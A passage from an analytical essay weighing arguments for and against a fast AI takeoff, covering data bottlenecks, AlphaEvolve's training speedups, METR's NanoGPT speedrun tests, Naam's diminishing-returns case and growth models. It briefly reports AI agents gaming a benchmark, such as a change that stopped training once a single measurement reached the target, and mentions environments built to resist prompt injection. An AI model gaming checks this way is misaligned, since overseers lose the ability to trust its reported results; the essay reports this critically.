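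Forethought is more concerned about data quality. So far, companies have mostly improved their data by bringing it closer to the best human work, for example by removing bad pages or paying experts for demonstrations. Once AI surpasses the experts, no better human work is left to collect, so AI has to create better examples itself. It may do this by thinking for longer or by setting problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Forethought expects this to be possible but harder, so it accepts that forecasts based on past software progress, including its own, could be too aggressive.

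AI may also lack training data about the methods it invents. Today's models understand the transformer because people have produced a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few AI-written papers wouldn't make up for it. An AI that matches human researchers on familiar methods could therefore fall behind them on its own inventions until it has produced enough teaching material or can learn from less.

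Forethought still expects progress to accelerate, because it thinks these handicaps will lengthen each step by about the same proportion. Suppose three steps would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If data problems make each step 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still half as long as the one before. But if data problems don't lengthen the first step, double the second and quadruple the third, each step takes 12 months and progress doesn't accelerate. The argument therefore depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. Forethought notes that data has already been approaching the level of the best human work in many areas, and that software progress there has plausibly not slowed. That would suggest a small handicap, though it doesn't show what happens above the human level.

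### Building a training environment

Much of the newer data consists of training environments, which are simulated settings where a model can act, each with a task and a way to score the result. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, in which an investor uses mostly borrowed money to buy a company abroad. An expert in such deals assembles the documents and spreadsheets a banker would have, sets the task and writes the criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments and train their models in them.

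Reed (2026) reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the environment builder Mechanize describes each environment as a week's work for one engineer, aimed at fixing one observed weakness in a leading model. At that rate, a thousand environments would take one engineer about 20 years, or a team of 80 three months. That is affordable for companies that, according to Transformer, spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing.

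Experts can be harder to find than money. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). McIntyre told Transformer that designing these tasks takes people who are very good at such attacks, and that a limited number are available to hire. He said anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop."

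AI can do part of this work. It can interview the expert, which is the first use that invertedpassion suggests for AI agents, and it could probably write much of the software. That would let each expert contribute to many more environments, but the knowledge would still come from a person. The shortage should be least severe in AI research, because an AI company employs the experts and can watch its own models fail at the work it wants them to learn.

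### Data for AI research and data for everything else

The sceptics dispute both the automation of AI research and the spread of AI's abilities to other fields afterwards. Transformer presents the debate mainly through the views of Tom Davidson of Forethought and Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the policy institute GovAI.

Reed thinks data will slow down even the automation of research. Researchers need taste, coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computer clusters, and much of the knowledge this takes exists only in their heads. Forethought partly agrees. It thinks data might significantly delay when AI can take over research, because models have plenty of code to learn from but far fewer demonstrations of good research judgement. If reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly between tasks, companies may have to build environments for most parts of a researcher's job.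 This version of the objection does apply to the software loop, but as a reason to expect a later start. It doesn't show that the loop would be slow once it was running.

Reed's own essay is mostly about other fields. For most jobs, he argues, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself, as if a chess program had to learn from commentary without seeing any games. Even an extremely efficient learner needs relevant data. Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because an AI in a data centre cannot tell whether its simulated customers or voters behave like real ones. Checks can mislead even in programming. Reed reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known coding benchmark.

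Forethought answers that AI would first develop a much more efficient way to learn, and would then need only a modest amount of real-world data. The same learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, even though a neural network trained on chess can't play Go. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Reed considers a similar plan for the staff of the chip manufacturer TSMC and expects it to go badly at first, since engineers would have to learn how to use this kind of data and then collect more. Many such delays could stretch the takeoff by several years. Forethought guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

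Reed's essay is therefore a poor argument against a fast takeoff confined to AI research, but a good one against assuming that success in AI research quickly produces expertise in everything else. Patel predicts both the takeoff and the spread of expertise, so he needs to answer the essay on each point.

### Hours in one field, months in another

The speed of feedback explains much of the difference between AI research and other fields. To improve the algorithm that adjusts a model during training, an automated researcher could compare two versions by training small models like Han's. A chip that performs 400 trillion calculations a second would finish one of Han's largest runs in about seven hours. The researcher could look at the result, change the algorithm and try again about 300 times in three months, while other automated researchers tested other ideas. The record of which guesses were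 right would also be data that a model could use to learn to make better guesses.

Now suppose the AI wants to get better at judging which proteins a new drug should target. After it chooses a protein, a laboratory needs three months of work with cells or animals to find out whether the choice was good. The AI gets one round of feedback in the time the other researcher gets 300. The laboratory could run a thousand experiments at once, but none could build on the others' results. A more capable AI would choose better experiments and learn more from each, but it would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

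The comparison supports Patel on the software loop and Reed on biology. But some questions in AI research are also slow to answer. If an algorithm's advantage appears only in a three-month training run, an automated researcher gets feedback on it no faster than the biologist does. Judgement about such algorithms could be hard to learn, even though AI research otherwise has plenty of quick tests.

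### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The strength of this objection depends largely on how much of the recent gains came from expert-made data. A leading AI company could measure this by extending Han's design to the later stages of training. It would train three copies of the same model, one with all the usual data, one without the expert-made data and one with AI-made data in its place, then compare them on real tasks that none of the data was designed for. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of their research spending that goes to data, which is easier to collect. That figure would help outsiders, though a company can spend a lot on data that improves its models very little.

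Researchers should also measure whether AI-built environments train models as well as human-built ones. They could give an AI system and a group of human experts the same list of a model's weaknesses, have each build environments to fix them, and train one copy of the model on each set. They would then test both copies on work that neither builder had seen, with separate tests for AI research and for fields such as biology. If the AI-built environments did as well in AI research, Wu's objection would be much weaker against the software loop, even if they failed in biology. If they did clearly worse in AI research, Patel's timetable would have to include the time needed to find experts and learn what they know.

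## AlphaEvolve as evidence that the loop has begun

Some people who expect a fast takeoff think AI is already improving itself. One popular example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms. It runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and the announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reported that the system had made Gemini faster to train. Romero (2025), in *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself*, wrote that "AlphaEvolve marks the dawn of recursive AI." The newsletter Micheal's Substack acknowledges that a 1% gain may seem small, but calls it "the first observable turns of a cycle" that leads towards superintelligence.

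AlphaEvolve did speed up the training of its own successors, which counts as recursive self-improvement in the broad sense that Ord uses. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one larger or quicker. Whether that is likely depends on which part of training AlphaEvolve improved and how much of the training that part accounts for.

### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a search in which an engineer first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns a score. The AlphaEvolve system then picks an earlier version from its database and puts it into a prompt with a few others as inspiration, along with their scores. Gemini proposes an edit, and AlphaEvolve applies it, runs the new version through the evaluator, and stores the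 result. The best versions become starting points for further edits, but the database also keeps a varied collection so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

AlphaEvolve gets most of its ideas from a fast version of Gemini and occasional better ones from a stronger version. It runs easy tests first, so only promising programs reach the tests that take more computing. It can use about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate because it needs thousands of candidates, rather than the millions that its predecessor, FunSearch, needed.

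Learning from earlier attempts makes a large difference. In *JAXBench* (2026), researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write faster kernels for Google's AI chips. A kernel is a small program that performs one heavily used operation on a chip. With 144 independent attempts per operation, the model produced a working kernel for only one of five operations. When it could build on its previous attempts, it succeeded on four, and with extra context it succeeded on all five.

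AlphaEvolve improves the programs Gemini writes without changing Gemini, whereas the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero changed the model itself. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future models on what AlphaEvolve has found, but they describe this as a next step.

### What it achieved at Google

The faster training came from a kernel that multiplies large matrices. The kernel cuts each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix and on the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule by timing candidates on real chips. It used half of the matrix shapes for the search and the other half to check the result. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, compared with several months of engineering work according to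 the paper, or weeks according to the announcement.

AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are idle. A new rule for ranking the machines leaves fewer of them in this state and recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind says the rule does this "continuously", meaning that the saving stays at 0.7% rather than growing.

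In the third result, AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, by removing unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. However, the design software that Google uses later in the process found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway. A later update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), says that the system has become a regular tool for designing TPUs. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation. The update doesn't state whether this is the same circuit or how much it improves the chip.

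Novikov and colleagues are more cautious than some of their readers. They call the gains to AlphaEvolve's own models and infrastructure "moderate" and say that each cycle of the loop takes months.

### How a 23% speedup becomes a 1% saving

If one part of a training run takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times as fast, its time falls from s to s/k, so the whole run gets shorter by s(1 − 1/k). AlphaEvolve made this kernel 23% faster, so k is 1.23 and 1 − 1/k is about 0.19. Total training time fell by 1%, so s must have been about 0.01/0.19, or 5%. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel infinitely fast, training would have taken only about 5% less time.

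A 1% saving in a three-month training run brings the finished model forward by about a day, and a kernel that took no time to run would bring it forward by about five. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a 1% saving is worth about three days of progress, and AI would have to find about 109 such savings a year to match the existing pace.

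AlphaEvolve might be fast enough to do that, since it needs only days for each kernel, but it would run out of kernels to speed up. Speeding up every part of training by 23% would equal about ten weeks of ordinary progress, and a second search through the same code would probably find less. The same formula applies to the engineers' time. If tuning kernels took a tenth of a team's hours, automating it completely would free only that tenth.

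### Growth spurts

In the example from Cunningham and colleagues, progress stalls because AI can reduce only one of two necessary parts of a computation. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, divided equally between the two parts, and AI repeatedly halves the time that the second part takes. The total falls to 75 hours, then to 62.5 and then to 56.25. The first halving cuts the total by 25%, the second by about 17% and the third by 10%. However good AI becomes at the second part, the run still takes more than 50 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

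Their model also shows that the kernel's small share of training time weakens the loop. When a part takes 5% of the time, making it 1% more efficient improves overall efficiency by only about 0.05%. A loop that runs only through this kernel is therefore about a twentieth as strong as one that improves the whole training program at the same rate. The loop weakens further as the kernel gets faster. After AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup, the kernel took only about 4.4% of training time, so a second 23% speedup would save less.

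A spurt can also end because the code is close to the best that the chip allows. In *AsmEvo* (2026), AI agents rewrote low-level code for AMD's AI chips. They made 15 basic benchmark kernels 1.56 times as fast on average. On two small sets of kernels already used in production, the average speedups were only 1.09 and 1.18 times. On five operations, the best methods in *JAXBench* produced kernels about 3.8 times as fast as an automatic compiler's code. Much of the difference probably comes from how well people had already optimised the starting code, so a large speedup on a benchmark is a poor guide to what AI could do for a leading company's training runs.

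Some of AlphaEvolve's later results are much larger than 1%. Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while improving the model's quality. This gain applies to the whole training run, not just a small part of it. But AlphaEvolve doesn't run on Klarna's model, so the improvement doesn't help AlphaEvolve find the next one. The result is evidence that AI can find large improvements to training, but not that a loop is under way.

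Google is also no longer the only organisation that can run this kind of search. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Its availability makes it easier to apply the method to more parts of training, including the slow ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as running finished models more efficiently, and less with new architectures. If they are right, the parts that AI does not improve will make up a growing share of the cost.

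### Why running the agent twice doesn't double the gain

Spending much more on AI agents might not get Google past these limits. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Once the robot has cleared those, running it longer yields no more apples.

Suppose that a program has 100 possible improvements and agents can reach 60 of them. If agents find half of the remaining reachable improvements for every $1,000 spent on them, they find 30 with the first $1,000, 15 with the second and 7.5 with the third. People can reach all 100, but they find only a tenth of whatever remains for every $1,000. Working alone, they would find 10, then 9, then 8.1, and would overtake the agents during the ninth $1,000 because the agents never get past 60. The best plan is to spend about $3,000 on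 agents and the rest on people.

A new AI model that can reach 70 improvements makes ten more available, and then its progress flattens too. In this account, AI research advances in jumps as new agents arrive, and people do the rest of the research. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur together in practice, partly because companies release models so often and human discoveries create new work for agents.

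The model still allows for a self-sustaining loop. Each generation of agents would have to improve its successor, without human help, by more than its predecessor improved it. That could happen if many improvements lie just beyond the reach of today's agents, because a slightly better agent would then find enough of them to build a much better one.

METR (2026) tested how quickly agents' gains flatten on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Participants may change almost anything about the training method, including the architecture. In two years they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR estimated from interviews with two of the most active contributors that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, which it values at roughly $2,500.

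METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to speed up a version that trained in about 86 seconds. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were random variation between runs. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did best, saving about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saved about 1%. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would make equal progress. It was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. With a larger budget, people would have made more progress than the agent.

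The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two models' ideas good enough to accept, and particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. But he described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs", and rejected some because they worked only by exploiting the exact target. One of these stopped training as soon as a single measurement reached the required accuracy.

The dollar figures are uncertain. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. METR thinks its agents wasted money on experiments, although it doubts that a more efficient setup would have produced much larger speedups. AI had already made some improvements to the starting version, so the easiest ones may have been gone. People and agents working together could do better than either alone, but METR didn't test this. Newer models could also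 change the results, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out.

### Small gains don't prove that AI can't find large ones

Sceptics would make the opposite mistake if they concluded from the 1% saving that AI can only make small improvements to existing code. Google used AlphaEvolve to search for a better way to choose tile sizes. That search could not have produced a new architecture or training method, even if AI can invent one.

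The size of a gain is also a poor measure of how hard it was to find. The best general method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices dates from 1969 and uses 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. That is only 2% fewer, but it was the first such improvement in 56 years. To find it, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a search program, including changes to its optimiser and the function it minimised. Researchers change the same kinds of components to improve the training of neural networks. The new multiplication method played no part in the faster training of Gemini, which came from the tile sizes.

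An experiment from 2026 also provides direct evidence that AI can improve training methods. Cunningham and Shetty describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days trying about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 helped, and together they reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these improvements when he worked on the same code by hand. Most were adjustments to settings, and he didn't yet consider them groundbreaking research.

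By comparison, a human contributor to the NanoGPT contest devised Muon, a new optimiser that cut training time by 21% in one step. Developers later used it to train much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. None of the AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty list is as deep. The contest is better evidence for the sceptics than AlphaEvolve's kernel, because the AI agents in it could change the architecture but mostly adjusted settings.

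But people rarely find an improvement comparable to Muon either. According to METR, no single contribution to the later part of the contest improved training time by more than 8%, yet together they reduced it by 57%. Small improvements can therefore add up to a large one, provided agents don't run out of them. The contest also favours methods that help tiny models, so it could miss an idea whose advantage appears only at large scale. Newer models in METR's test found real improvements where older ones found none, so it would be risky to assume that AI will keep finding only shallow ones.

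### Gains that would show a strengthening loop

Google could test the claim directly by giving each new version of Gemini the same budget and chips and having it try, without human help, to reduce the cost of training the next version. It would measure each saving as a share of the whole training cost. If successive versions saved 1%, 2% and 4%, that would be good evidence of a strengthening loop, especially since each would start from a program that its predecessors had already improved. If they saved 4%, 2% and 1%, and the savings kept halving, the total would never exceed 8%.

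The savings would also have to become large compared with ordinary progress, which already cuts the cost of a given capability by about two-thirds a year. That is unlikely unless AI improves the parts of training that use the most computing. A new method that halved the computing a model needs would save ten times as much as cutting the running time of AlphaEvolve's kernel to zero.

The loop also requires cheaper training to lead to better searches. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does worse when it uses only a small model, so a more capable Gemini should help it find more. They didn't measure how much the 1% saving in training improved Gemini, and the effect was probably tiny. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the share of their technical advances that AI produced. To test this link, the companies would also need to report how much each advance saved and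 which model found it.

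## Ramez Naam's argument from diminishing returns

AlphaEvolve's search for faster kernels had diminishing returns on a small scale. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who predicted the rise of solar power and batteries early, thinks AI research as a whole faces the same problem. His essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026) is the fullest popular case against a fast takeoff based on diminishing returns. It appeared in September on Noahpinion, the blog of the economics writer Noah Smith, who had debated the subject with Naam in private and calls himself agnostic.

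Naam thinks AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman in some narrow fields, and he expects it to progress faster than almost any other technology. But he doubts that its self-improvement would run away, even if AI did all the research. He writes that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away." He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

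Naam argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources because ideas get harder to find, that progress so far shows no sign of accelerating, and that the feedback loop, judging by current data, is too weak for a fast takeoff. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### Why rising costs don't rule out an explosion

Economists who write about AI usually take their evidence that progress gets harder from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In fields such as farming, computer chips and drug development, a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers. AI research has also used up some easy gains, since each discovery can be made only once. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding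 a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

But discovering a new drug doesn't give a laboratory more researchers. In those fields, every extra researcher had to come from the human population, whereas better AI software can provide more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

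Economists describe the race between harder ideas and growing effort with one equation. If A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort, then

dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) says how much extra effort speeds up research, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) says how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · E^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, E stays the same while A rises, so growth slows down. Naam is right about that case.

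Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the added difficulty.

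Chan and colleagues work through a case in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each time the software doubles in quality, keeping growth at the same rate takes 1.65 times as much effort, but the better software supplies twice as much effort. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

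By then the software would be about 370 times as good as at the start, assuming that r stays the same throughout. The calculation also uses a high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, whereas Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1. With the same r and first doubling time, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast if λ is 1, and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. An r above 1 therefore guarantees acceleration in this model, but not a fast takeoff.

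In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) makes a separate argument that bears on λ. He doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. This argument is more relevant to fast takeoff than the one from rising costs, because it would still apply after full automation. In the worked case, if β stays at 1.01, progress slows for any λ below that value.

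### Where estimates of r come from

Nobody can yet observe a fully automated AI company, so researchers estimate r from past progress. If software improves at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, for example, r is 1. Chan and colleagues rely on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues describe the uncertainty as substantial, and Ho and Whitfill think settling the matter will take experiments.

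Past growth in computing power can make r look higher than it is. Suppose software becomes three times as efficient each year while the number of researchers doubles. Counting only the researchers gives an r of 1.58. But if the number of chips for their experiments also grows 3.3-fold a year, and researchers account for a third of research costs and chips for the rest, total effort grows about 2.8-fold and r is only 1.07. These inputs are illustrative but close to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect. In a software explosion, the number of chips would stay fixed, which could separately limit progress.

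Some algorithms work best in large training runs, so gains that come from adding chips can also be mistaken for gains from new ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each token. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 calculations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A company that adopts it early and then buys more chips will become more efficient without discovering anything new. With a fixed number of chips, that rise in efficiency would stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further gains once they have outgrown the available training compute.

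Davidson agrees that such algorithms weaken the case for a software explosion, but he thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training compute grows only about 1.5-fold in three months. If the advantage in his example increases evenly with scale, that growth adds about 4% to measured efficiency, compared with a total gain of about 32% a quarter when efficiency triples each year. Several such algorithms together would add more. The problem affects estimates that compare algorithms many years apart much more, because compute grew far more in between.

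A larger source of uncertainty is how fast AI software improves. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all stages of development combined. If research effort triples each year, r could be anywhere from 0.37 to 2.1. Effort may also have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If its software hasn't improved correspondingly faster, r is now lower than the older data suggest.

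### More researchers and better researchers

The standard equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, finds this implausible and separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, so raising it is like adding researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all.

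In Tadepalli's model, capability and efficiency can't replace each other. If AI can do half of the tasks, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can raise research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do three-quarters of the tasks, the limit is about 35-fold. Both figures use Tadepalli's assumption about how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Capability alone isn't enough either, because an AI that could do every task but didn't become more efficient would have to spread the same amount of labour over all of them.

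An explosion therefore requires the returns for both capability and efficiency to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, close to Forethought's odds of about 50% for software alone. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. When efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its assumed range, no simulation produces an explosion, and when it is in the fastest fifth, 85% do.

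Tadepalli's result gives sceptics a better argument than the general observation that ideas get harder to find. An efficiency return of 1.07 is barely enough for an explosion, so a slightly lower rate of efficiency progress would prevent one. The model also assumes that experiments and training runs both have enough computing power, so the true odds could be lower than 49%.

Tadepalli's capability estimate also has a weakness, because it relies on METR's time horizon. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the AI completes half the time. On METR's tests, it has doubled every four to seven months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of this kind with new data from OpenAI and Google on AI performance in the companies' own work. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the projected task length is 33 times what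 OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. From June to October, OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than the projections did.

In Tadepalli's model, the time horizon's slow growth matters more than its low level, because the capability return depends on how quickly the horizon lengthens. If the horizon lengthens less than about 29% as fast in real research as on METR's tests, the capability return falls below 1 and there is no explosion, however efficient AI becomes. But an 80% success rate is a strict standard, because no AI could reach it if more than a fifth of the tasks that staff assign are impossible. Naam responds to this objection, among others.

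### How weak is the loop today?

Naam's claim that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak takes into account more than the condition on r, because it includes how much AI now adds to research. His chart uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, who find a much smaller gap.

They get their threshold, a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by multiplying three quantities. The first is r, which they set at 1 because both software efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. The second is the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute increases by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The third is the increase in research effort from each extra point. For the product to be above 1,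 each point has to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's research would therefore have to become about 15% more productive when it switched from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time found that AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

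Two changes to the inputs are enough to produce a gap as large as Naam's. One is to assume a smaller gain in productivity, such as the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The other is to include chips as an input to research, since AI mainly speeds up people's work. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If AI raises the productivity of only that third, its effect on total research effort is much smaller. The table shows how much stronger the loop would have to be in each case, with the gain spread over 16 points on the index and r at 1.

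| Gain in workers' productivity | Strengthening needed if the gain applies to all research effort | Strengthening needed if it applies to a third of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 times | 3.6 times | 11 times |
| 1.4 times | 7.3 times | 22 times |

Naam's range of 5 to 10 is therefore reasonable, but the data also fit other ranges. An AI company could narrow the range with a randomised trial, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. It could give some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress. Measuring only coding speed would leave out much of what matters for research progress.

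Some critics object that the index isn't the ideal measure of AI progress, but its units matter little for this calculation. If the index awarded two points for every one it awards now, the same improvement in algorithms would bring twice as many points, but each point would add about half as much to research effort, so the strength of the loop would stay the same. It would be a more serious problem if the index rose because of skills that don't help AI research.

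### From today's loop to full automation

Naam asks whether fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, but these measurements come from companies in which people still do much of the research. In the equation, full automation means that software that is 1% better adds 1% to research effort. If r is 1 and the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs, software that is 1% better currently adds 0.1% to 0.2% to research effort. Full automation would then make the loop 5 to 10 times stronger, enough to close the gap that Naam describes.

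Even then, an r of exactly 1 would only keep progress at a constant rate. Research effort might also rise by less than 1% if AI researchers don't have enough chips for their experiments. But a weak loop today is compatible with an explosion after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the loop to strengthen as AI improves. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

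Naam's measurement is good evidence that AI progress is not already self-sustaining. To use it as evidence against a later explosion, he would have to show that automation will stop short of the share of research an explosion requires, or that r is below 1 when the number of chips stays fixed.

Some people who expect a fast takeoff make the opposite mistake and quote an r above 1 as if full automation had already happened. Chan and colleagues state that their tenfold speedup starts from full automation. Without that condition, an r of 1.39 is no basis for predicting how much faster progress will be 17 months from now.

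The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to a similar leap in interpretations of an Anthropic chart about automation. He points out that delegating tasks to AI isn't the same as automating them, and that automating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress, let alone lead to an intelligence explosion. The chart's highest level of automation is still at 0%, and he thinks even that level means only that AI completes individual tasks autonomously. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

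Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If that meant AI could do 26% of research tasks, an unlimited supply of AI labour would raise research output at most about 2.2-fold in Tadepalli's model. The rapid increase is better evidence for a fast takeoff than the 26% level, because the model depends on how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks.

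If that share stopped shrinking at 10%, as Narayanan's view might suggest, progress could not keep accelerating forever, but the limit on research output would still be several hundred times what people could produce alone. A fast takeoff could therefore happen even with a permanent human bottleneck, provided there were enough AI researchers and chips to get near that limit.

### Is progress already accelerating?

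In September, Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. Whether a graph shows acceleration depends partly on its scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about the same number of points each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, so a straight line on the index can reflect exponential growth in compute and efficiency. Naam is right that steady progress of this kind takes exponentially more resources. To show self-sustaining acceleration, the line would have to bend upwards without faster growth in staff or chips.

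In November, METR reported such a bend at Anthropic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the findings in his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He writes that Anthropic's models have improved on the index about twice as fast (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty.

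There are reasons to be cautious about the report. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned it shortly before its planned stock market listing and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence might help competitors. In his November essay, Naam acknowledges METR's finding but calls the redactions irresponsible. The report is still direct evidence against his September claim, as is the recent acceleration in the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models.

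This doesn't prove the loop can sustain itself. Companies like Anthropic have also been adding staff and chips, and a one-time boost from AI coding tools could double the pace without leading to further acceleration. Mowshowitz says a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

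A lack of acceleration would not have ruled out an explosion either. While people do most of the research, even a large improvement in AI adds little to total research effort, and harder problems can cancel out the benefit. The most informative evidence would be how the pace changes as AI takes over more of the work. If the pace doubled again in less time, without faster growth in staff or chips, Naam's case would be much weaker. If AI did nearly all the research and the pace still didn't rise, that would be strong evidence that he is right about diminishing returns.

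## Anthropic's code figures as evidence of faster research

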